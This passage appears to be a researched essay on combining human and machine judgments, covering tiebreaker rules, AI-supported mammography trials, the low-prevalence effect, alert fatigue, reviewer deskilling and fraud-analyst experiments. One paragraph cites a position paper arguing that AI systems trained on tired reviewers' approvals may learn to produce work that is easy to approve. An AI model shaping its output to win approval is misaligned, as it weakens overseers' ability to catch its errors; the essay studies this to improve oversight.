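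These people were too reluctant to change their answers, whereas the doctors in the heart-sound study changed theirs too easily. The tiebreaker rule works the same way in both cases because nobody has to decide how much to trust the machine.

In the published averages, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, while the person was right and the AI wrong in 13%.

| How the disagreement ends | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Correct decisions gained per 100 cases |
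|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| An independent tiebreaker decides | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 100% | 0% | 21.0 |

On average, then, the tiebreakers did no better than accepting the AI's answer. The figures are rounded and don't show differences between datasets, so a small gain or loss is still possible. They also give an advantage over advice of 3.5 points, compared with the researchers' direct estimate of 4.45. But most of the improvement over advice seems to have come from following a good AI more often.

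That is a weakness if the AI's errors are the ones that matter most. The tiebreaker rule was about 12 points less accurate than advice on cases the AI got wrong, and about 10 points more accurate on cases the AI got right. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the gains outweighed the losses. The losses would cancel the gains if mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong did about three times as much harm as mistakes on the others.

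The rule also takes more labour than advising one person. It needed a second person in 20% of cases when experts judged colonoscopy videos and in 49% when online workers judged hotel reviews. The researchers compared the rule with a single advised person and did not test letting that person get a second opinion equally often, so the extra labour may explain part of the gain.

An organisation could limit the cost by using junior staff for the first judgment and its best people as tiebreakers. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the weakest third of people did 17 points better with a tiebreaker from the strongest third than with advice. With a tiebreaker from the weakest third, everyone did slightly worse than with advice. The 17-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they fed into the rule, so lucky answers raised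 both a person's rank and the rule's measured accuracy.

People who saw explanations of the AI's answers were usually less accurate than the tiebreaker rule. The rule was clearly better in 11 of the 16 conditions with explanations, about equal in two, and worse in three. Those three all used the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The rule's largest loss, six points, came when people saw the AI's answer and a statement of how accurate the AI was. When people have almost no skill at a task, learning that the AI is good at it helps more than consulting another equally unskilled person.

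These analyses all recombine judgments that people had already made. In real use, a tiebreaker who sees only disputed cases would know that each one was difficult, and might guess which answer came from the machine. Nobody can tell from these datasets how much that would affect the results.

### Errors that people and machines share

The formula gives a combined accuracy of 83% for people who are right 70% of the time and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, assuming that people do equally well on the cases the classifier gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If people are instead right on 75% of the cases the classifier gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong, their overall accuracy is still 70%. But two people then both reject the classifier's answer correctly in 0.2 × 0.5² = 5% of cases and wrongly in 0.8 × 0.25² = 5%, so the rule is right 80% of the time, the same as the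 classifier alone.

The rule is also less accurate when people make the same errors. If the second person always repeated the first person's answer, the rule would be only as accurate as one person, at 70%, and the organisation would pay for two people in every disagreement.

Berger and colleagues modelled both kinds of dependence and found that when both are strong, no combination of human and machine accuracy lets the rule beat both the machine alone and a majority vote of three people. They then tested the rule on six datasets. Only one, on deepfakes, comes from a study also used in the comparison with advice. The rule beat a majority of three people by 2 to 10 points while using 28% to 44% fewer judgments, and it also beat majorities of 15. But it did worse than the machine alone on all six datasets. In five of them, people's answers were more strongly correlated with each other's than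 with the machine's, so a second person often repeated the first one's mistake.

When two people and a classifier decide by majority vote, adjusting the classifier's threshold changes the balance between misses and false alarms, which is useful for detection. If the threshold is so strict that the classifier flags nothing, an item counts as positive only when both people flag it. If the classifier flags everything, one person's flag is enough. In every dataset, at least one threshold between these extremes produced fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a vote among three people.

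The formula also applies separately to real targets and innocent items. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, if a second, equally good reviewer breaks ties and all errors are independent, the system would catch about 93 violations and raise about 188 false alarms, compared with 90 and 495 for the classifier alone. The reviewers would do about 11,400 readings in total, compared with 585 when one reviewer checks only the flagged posts.

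### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. European guidelines recommend this double reading, with further discussion to settle difficult cases. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that a meta-analysis found the second reader adds about 0.44 detected cancers per 1,000 women. That is a modest gain for twice the reading, and many countries are short of radiologists.

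The two readings of a mammogram aren't always independent. In Germany they are, and if either reader finds something suspicious, a conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion.

The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* sorts the uses of AI in this process into three groups: replacing one of the readers, determining how many people read a scan, and marking suspicious areas for people to look at. The Swedish MASAI trial combined the last two, so it tested routing and advice more than independent judgment.

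### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Skåne to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI, a commercial program called Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

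The radiologists saw the score from the start. For the riskier scans, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to look at the scan before switching the marks on. They were also told to call back women whose scans were in roughly the riskiest 1%, unless the flag was obviously a false alarm.

Showing the score was deliberate. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe it as introducing a "beneficial bias". A low score should make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high one should make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. This relies on anchoring, so a radiologist reading alone may overlook a cancer that the AI scored as low risk, much as wrong suggestions misled radiologists in the mammography experiments described earlier. The radiologists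 didn't follow the AI blindly, however, and called back only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of cancers caught (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

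The 44% reduction in reading had already appeared in the interim results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, including the recall figures and the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. False alarms barely changed, so the radiologists with AI support weren't finding more cancers simply by calling back more healthy women.

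The trial mainly tested whether cutting the reading would cause more cancers to be missed. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set beforehand as the most they would accept. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the new procedure is not much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that it is better.

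The rise in recall also needs careful interpretation. Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some will be dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them leads to needless treatment.

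The types of cancer are mostly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and AI support did not increase detection of the lowest-grade ones. Results from the next round of screening should show how many of the additional cancers standard reading would have caught later.

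Radiologists in the trial knew which group each scan belonged to, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group to read. The AI arm combined a risk score, marks on the image, special instructions and a different number of readers, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The trial leader, Kristina Lång, told AuntMinnieEurope (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that the team is now running the AI on the standard group's scans so that it can compare radiologists' errors with and without AI support on scans with similar scores.

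### Germany's safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a larger German study of about 462,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal, and radiologists could see that tag before reading. For the most suspicious scans, radiologists made their first judgment without an alert from the software. If they judged such a scan normal, a "safety net" alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

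The alert can prompt a radiologist to change a reading from "normal" to "suspicious" but never the reverse, so it targets missed cancers. It appeared 2,233 times among about 261,000 women screened with AI support. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, just under half, and as a result 541 women were called back and 204 were diagnosed with cancer. About 38% of the women called back after an alert had cancer, compared with roughly 15% of all women called back in the study.

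Eisemann and colleagues say these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because a case went to the conference if either reader found it suspicious, so the other reader might have sent some of them anyway. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

Overall, the study estimated 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 18%. It also estimated that slightly fewer women were called back with AI support. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, so needless treatment is a greater concern here than in Sweden.

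The comparison is also less reliable because radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI. Some used it mainly for scans tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The researchers had to change their planned analysis and correct for this statistically. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Several other checks gave results close to the corrected ones, but they can't replace random assignment.

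PRAIM also recorded what radiologists contributed on scans that the AI tagged as normal with high confidence. The AI group had about 155,000 such scans. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of them to a conference and called back 1,905 women, about 95 for each of the 20 cancers found. In a calculation where the AI cleared all these scans without a radiologist reading them, detection stayed nearly 17% above the standard group, call-backs fell by 15% and the reading workload fell by more than half. Deciding whether finding those 20 cancers justifies the extra work and false alarms requires weighing harms, which accuracy doesn't measure.

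### Would the AI alone have done as well?

MASAI and PRAIM both compared people using AI with people working without it. They show augmentation, but since neither let the AI decide alone, they can't show synergy. Some of these programs already catch more cancers than a radiologist does. In a test of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the AI caught 54% of cancers and the first human reader 44%, with slightly more false alarms from the AI. (Both figures are low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.)

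Indirect evidence suggests that people still help, mainly by removing false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of AI working alone and found that it caught about 73% of cancers and wrongly flagged about 7.6% of healthy women. In MASAI's AI group, the figures were 80.5% and 1.5%. The studies used different programs, thresholds and groups of women, and their results varied widely, so this comparison is rough and does not measure synergy.

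The closest thing to a direct test is ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI read each scan independently, and any case that at least one of them flagged went to a discussion. Since every woman had all three readings, the researchers could later calculate how many cancers any combination would have found. According to Ciurescu and colleagues, one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI as the only first reader found 0.98 times as many. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore raised detection by about 6%. Even the AI-only result depended on radiologists, though, because they decided in the discussion whom to call back.

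The judgments also stop being independent during that discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that among women called back, cancer was more common if the AI had flagged the scan than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been better, or the radiologists may have wanted stronger evidence before acting on a flag from a machine. If they did, they probably dismissed some real cancers that they would have pursued if a colleague had raised the flag. A programme could test this by not telling the radiologists in the discussion whether a person or the AI had raised each flag.

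## Rare targets, heavy workloads and reviewers' skill

The breast-screening studies tested readers during actual screening work, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. In laboratory experiments on detection, half the items are typically targets. A reviewer who does well in a balanced experiment may do much worse in a job where targets are rare, cases keep coming and the machine is nearly always right.

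### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the problem in 2005 with simulated baggage searches. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence here means the share of targets among the items a person sees, which can differ from the base rate among all items.

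Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before calling something a target (a Hedges' g of 1.8), but their ability to tell targets from other items barely changed. The researchers found no clear difference between novices and professionals. The average of 1.8 may be too high because the largest shifts came from small studies.

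Some extra strictness makes sense. Suppose a share p of items are targets and a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm. To minimise harm, a reviewer should flag an item when what they see is at least

(1 − p) / (pk)

times as likely to come from a target as from an innocent item. If the two errors are equally bad, this figure is 1 when half the items are targets and 99 when 1% are. But if a miss is 99 times as bad, the figure at 1% is 1 again, and the reviewer should be no stricter than in a balanced test with equal costs. People don't seem to adjust this fully. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but prevalence still affected their searches more than reward did.

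Specialists miss rare targets at work too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of scans. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but when six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

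Rarity may not explain the whole difference. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If the radiologists had only become stricter about flagging scans, the rate should have fallen to about 10%, according to the standard model of such decisions. With just 50 healthy scans, the gap between 10% and 20% could be due to chance, but the radiologists may also have read less accurately in the clinic for some other reason.

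Detection may get much worse when targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A particular sign of cancer may be that rare even where cancer is not.

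### Planting known targets

Most attempts to keep people from missing rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at made no difference, and making them wait before answering didn't remove the effect. Studies of two people searching together have had conflicting results.

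The most promising remedy is to plant known targets. Wolfe's team inserted short bursts in which half the items were targets, and told people after each item whether they were right. Of seven measures the team tried, this was the only one that helped people find more rare targets, though it also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Airport screeners also did better on a set of bags with many threats, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement lasted into a final set where threats were rare again. (Practice may explain part of that, since the final set was the fifth.)

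Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the task instead. Students searched for a T among L-shapes, and 10% of 250 displays contained one. The researchers then added 50 displays that each contained a T, which they pointed out afterwards. Students found more of the other Ts, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. But one display in six was now planted, which raised the share of displays containing a T from 10% to 25%. Later experiments suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly help people find similar targets.

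Many airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags to train and monitor screeners. A bank could plant known frauds among its payments in the same way, but these may not help analysts notice a new kind of fraud. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not raise recall above the level achieved with a second reader.

Feedback can also make reviewers' performance worse. Berger and colleagues' review of human-machine experiments suggested that feedback helps people learn when to trust a machine. But in searches for rare targets, Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in studies that gave feedback after every item. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was present, which probably strengthens reviewers' expectation of finding nothing.

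Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes do the opposite and widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. A content moderator might then start flagging posts they would once have allowed.

### How the classifier changes what reviewers see

A classifier changes how often reviewers encounter targets. In the example of 10,000 posts, 1% broke the rules. Among the 585 flagged posts, 15% did, so reviewers who check flags should be less prone to the low-prevalence effect than reviewers who read everything. Only 0.1% of the 9,415 unflagged posts broke the rules. The earlier calculation assumed that a reviewer would recognise 80% of violations in either group, which is probably too optimistic for the unflagged posts.

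Reviewers of a nearly perfect classifier face the same difficulty, because the errors they are looking for are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 400 decisions a day, or 100,000 a year, and the classifier is right 99.9% of the time. The reviewer will see about 100 errors a year, or two a week. In a balanced test of 100 cases, they would see 50 errors in one sitting, as many as they see in six months at work. If they miss 7% of errors in the test but 30% at work, they will miss 30 errors a year instead of the seven expected from the test. If they also wrongly reverse one in a thousand correct decisions, they will introduce about 100 errors a year while correcting 70.

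The 30% figure comes from searches where 1% of the images contained a target. Errors here are ten times rarer, and few studies have tested targets that rare, so the real figure could be higher.

Experiments on supervision support the same conclusion. In one described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people noticed more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but even then they detected errors less well than people who did the task by hand.

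A failure may restore reviewers' attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects immediately after a visibly failed task, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single correct task seems to have been enough for people to relax, though the numbers are small.

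In face matching, targets are often rare and the automated system very accurate. At a border, for example, few travellers use somebody else's passport. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an earlier experiment in which people missed nearly 50% of mismatched pairs of faces when a tenth of all pairs were mismatched, and 25% when half were. In their own experiments, a tenth of the pairs were mismatched and participants saw the answers of a system that was always right. Every participant still got some pairs wrong. Participants were more inclined to call a pair a match when they saw the system's verdict without its similarity score. Because the system made no mistakes, the experiments couldn't measure how many of its errors people would catch.

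### Long watches and too many alerts

People also miss rare signals more often the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The evidence for it applies less directly to reviewers than the evidence for the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the classic vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A radiologist can therefore still find a tumour after a moment's inattention, although a tired one can stop looking too early.

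Alert fatigue is a different problem, in which people respond less to a type of alert after seeing it many times. Hospital prescribing software, for example, warns doctors when a patient may be allergic to a drug. Topaz and colleagues found that doctors at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of these warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, so the share they accepted fell by about a quarter. Fatigue could explain this, but the alerts could also have got worse, in which case the doctors were right to override more of them.

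Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Doctors may have too much to process, or they may stop noticing an alert that keeps repeating. Fewer alerts overall would address the first problem and fewer repeats the second, though both may contribute. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit, and by 10% when repeated alerts rose by 5%.

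A heavy workload also limits the time for each decision. The reviewer with 400 cases a day has about a minute for each in a seven-hour shift, and half a minute if the volume doubles. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task. But the extra time may be a result of closer attention rather than its cause, since forced delays did little to help people searching for rare targets. Setting a minimum time per case may therefore slow reviews without making them more accurate.

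### Choosing and training reviewers

Some people are much better reviewers than others. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgments of how similar two faces looked with those of face-recognition algorithms. The study covered six commercial and open-source systems, and nearly 4,000 participants took a standard test of face-recognition ability (CU Boulder Today, *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026). People who scored higher agreed with the algorithms more. The difference was 15% or more, depending on the system (University of Notre Dame, *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*).

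The study supports testing reviewers before giving them the job. It doesn't show that high scorers catch more of the algorithm's errors, because it measured how closely people agreed with the algorithm about which faces look similar. A reviewer who sees faces as the algorithm does may share its mistakes, so an organisation should also test candidates on cases that its own algorithm got wrong.

Tests are a better guide to reviewers' skill than experience is. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers matched unfamiliar faces no better than untrained people. In Germany, passport officers outperformed novices, but the longest-serving officers did worse. Professional facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, do reliably better.

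Training can help where reviewers can't know what the next target will look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes teaching novices to recognise 14 categories of safe item instead of weapons. In simulated baggage screening, the novices could then search effectively for items that did not belong. A fraud team might similarly train analysts to recognise the many kinds of legitimate payment, though nobody seems to have tested that.

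### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Reviewers who trust a machine may try less hard within a single session. More worryingly, using the machine for a long time may weaken their skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies done without it, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

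Nobody assigned these periods at random, so the decline may reflect differences between the patients or a fall in detection that was already happening. Once the software was available, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined with it. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they couldn't adjust for any they hadn't recorded. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become used to waiting for the software's marks.

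A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
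|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors using the software was statistically significant. After the software was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were an estimated 7% lower than at the start, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds fell by 31% after adjustment. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths. The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group, so ordinary learning over many months could have hidden some loss. Some inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase.

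Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be little help to an organisation whose reviewers use a classifier every day, because it needs their independent judgment while the classifier is running.

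In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reports no new experiment, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. They add that if developers train AI systems on people's approvals, tired reviewers may teach those systems to produce work that is easy to approve, which would weaken review further.

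One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that its user has to follow and authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it isn't evidence that supervising agents damages skill. The paper's claims about lost skill have weaker support than its claims about fading attention. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on lasting damage, and much of the paper's other evidence comes from self-reports or from tasks such as essay writing.

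They propose remedies that don't depend on settling that dispute, including planted errors, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They warn that monitoring reviewers this closely is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results. Unaided practice on closed cases with known outcomes would put no live decision at risk. If the organisation kept the scores, it could also see whether its reviewers were getting worse.

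## Fraud review

Online retailers often combine routing with advice. A classifier decides the clear payments, and analysts decide the doubtful ones after seeing its score. Wrongly approving or rejecting a payment costs the retailer money, so researchers can calculate the cost of mistakes, which makes fraud a good test of whether human review is worthwhile.

### What happens to a payment

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the fraud review system at one large retailer in late 2019. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, scored each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved payments scoring below 500 (82.1% of the total) and refused those scoring above 617 (3.2%). Analysts decided the rest, along with some payments with scores outside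 the 500–617 range that the retailer's own rules picked out.

Besides the score, analysts saw the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's location and device, and the history of the card or account. They could accept the payment, refuse it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. Escalation usually led to the right answer but took about ten minutes.

### Two experiments with the same three analysts

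In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing the score helps analysts. Three professional analysts judged 200 real payments from the review band without the score and another 200 with it, then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that had most affected the score. Half of the payments were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or refuse them.

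Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the same set of payments, but gave each analyst only payments new to them. They restored the real fraud rate in the band, 15%, allowed escalation, and used 500 payments for each condition. They also measured the money lost through mistakes, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: time | 2022: money lost |
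|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s | 9.7–11.6% |

In 2021, analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, without the classifier's score. With the score, they were no more accurate than chance. In 2022, the score made analysts significantly more accurate, but the amount of money lost hardly changed.

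### Counting errors in money

The 2022 measure starts from the value of a customer. The researchers estimated that an honest customer's future purchases are worth three times the current payment, so accepting an honest payment of $100 is worth $400 to the retailer. Refusing it costs $80 on average. There is a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale, because the customer may not try another card, and a 10% chance of losing the $300 of future business. Accepting a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300, since the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. The share of money lost is therefore

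(3 × value of frauds accepted + 0.8 × value of honest payments refused) ÷ (4 × value of all honest payments).

Missing a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as refusing an honest payment of the same size. By the break-even rule for overruling, refusing a payment makes sense when the chance of fraud is above 0.8/3.8, or about 21%.

Because 15% of the payments were fraudulent, accepting every payment would have been correct 85% of the time, which is more accurate than the analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and honest payments are the same size on average, accepting everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, while the analysts lost about 9%. A retailer that judged its analysts by accuracy would therefore conclude that it didn't need them.

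The same arithmetic explains why the score made analysts more accurate without clearly saving money. With the score, they refused 12% of honest payments instead of 19%, but they still caught only about half of the frauds, and missing a fraud costs more than refusing an honest payment.

The cost figures are rough estimates that the researchers chose after talking to the analysts. They tried many other values and never found a significant difference in money lost between conditions. A bigger weakness is that the measure counts every escalated payment as correct and leaves out the cost of the senior analyst's time, so an analyst who escalated everything would appear to lose nothing.

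Fewer escalations also account for most of the time saved. The published times include an extra ten minutes for each escalated payment, and the share escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2% when analysts saw the score. This drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment, so analysts' own work became only about six seconds faster. Some of that gain may come from practice, because analysts always reviewed payments without the score before reviewing payments with it.

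### Why the answers differed

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the balanced sample may have hurt the analysts in 2021, because they expected much less fraud. It did lower their accuracy. If they had had the same error rates on a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been right 77% of the time without the score, almost exactly the 2022 figure.

But with the score, the analysts would have been right only 72% of the time, so correcting the fraud rate doesn't reverse the 2021 result. Measuring the losses in money doesn't reverse it either. If payments are of equal size, losses are about 12% without the score and 14% with it. Either the analysts responded to the score differently in 2022, or the 2021 result was partly chance. Chance is a serious possibility, because the analysts judged only about 100 honest payments and 100 frauds with the score and as many without it, and the fall in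 accuracy was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08).

The experiments also produced different results for explanations. In the 2021 experiment, explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost by showing the score, but the effect was not significant. In the 2022 experiment, they did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce the money lost, and two of the three kinds made analysts significantly slower. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested sham explanations, built from either random features or irrelevant facts, such as whether the amount contained a 4. Analysts rated these as poor but lost about as much money with them (9.0% and 9.7%) as with real explanations, which mainly made analysts feel more certain.

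Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, although they were all that the organisation had available. Each 2022 condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a modest benefit from explanations could have gone unnoticed. The classifier is also an older type, and a newer one might leave analysts with different payments to judge.

### Would a model do better without the analysts?

Neither experiment compared the analysts with the classifier alone. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides that comparison for the 2022 payments. When analysts saw only the score and the payment details, they lost 9.2% of the possible revenue, while the classifier would have lost 13.3%. (The analysts' figure differs slightly from the 8.9% above, probably because of how the researchers processed the data.) Analysts also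 lost less than the classifier in all three conditions with explanations. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the analysts had the advantage of being able to escalate. The classifier is also likely to be weakest in the review band.

A model trained on the band itself is a tougher comparison for the analysts. Martin and colleagues trained new random forests on 1,000 payments from the band, using the information that analysts saw. They wanted a cheap way to test explanations, not a replacement for analysts, but the new models lost less money than the analysts in three of the four comparisons. The researchers chose the models' settings using the same payments they tested them on, which makes the models look slightly better than they are.

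Their counts for the three conditions with explanations also show whether the analysts or the new models were right when they disagreed. The following shares of fraud combine the three conditions and exclude escalated payments.

| | Analyst accepted | Analyst refused |
|---|---|---|
| New model would accept | 8% of 1,103 payments | 11% of 119 payments |
| New model would refuse | 37% of 145 payments | 66% of 88 payments |

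Refusing a group of payments is more profitable than accepting it when more than 21% of the payments are fraudulent. Of the payments that analysts refused but the new model would have accepted, 11% were fraudulent. Of those that analysts accepted but the model would have refused, 37% were. If payments in each group are of similar size, the retailer should have followed the model in both cases, accepting the first group and refusing the second.

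The analysts still knew something useful. Among payments the model would have refused, 66% were fraudulent where the analyst also refused, against 37% where the analyst did not. That difference could help a retailer decide which customers to telephone, even where it isn't enough to change the decision. But before a retailer concludes that its analysts beat the classifier, it should train a model on past cases from the review band and compare the analysts with that model.

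### Who should review which payment

Analysts can review only a small share of payments. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) give 5% as an example in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, and point out that most learning-to-defer methods ignore such limits. If one analyst is better than everyone else at every kind of case, those methods send every case to that person.

When time is limited, the best analyst should take the cases where their advantage over other analysts matters most. Suppose a senior analyst is right 95% of the time on payments like A and 90% on payments like B, while a junior analyst is right 90% of the time on A and 60% on B. Each has time for one payment. If the senior analyst takes A, where they are more accurate, the expected number of errors is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. If the senior analyst takes B, it is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. But if a mistake costs $2,000 on A and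 $100 on B, the senior analyst should take A, because the expected loss is then $140, compared with $210 if the junior analyst takes it.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of assignment. One program estimates the probability of fraud, and another uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. Training gives more weight to cases where a mistake would cost more. A solver then assigns each batch of cases together, within each analyst's daily limit. The method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is usually all a fraud team has.

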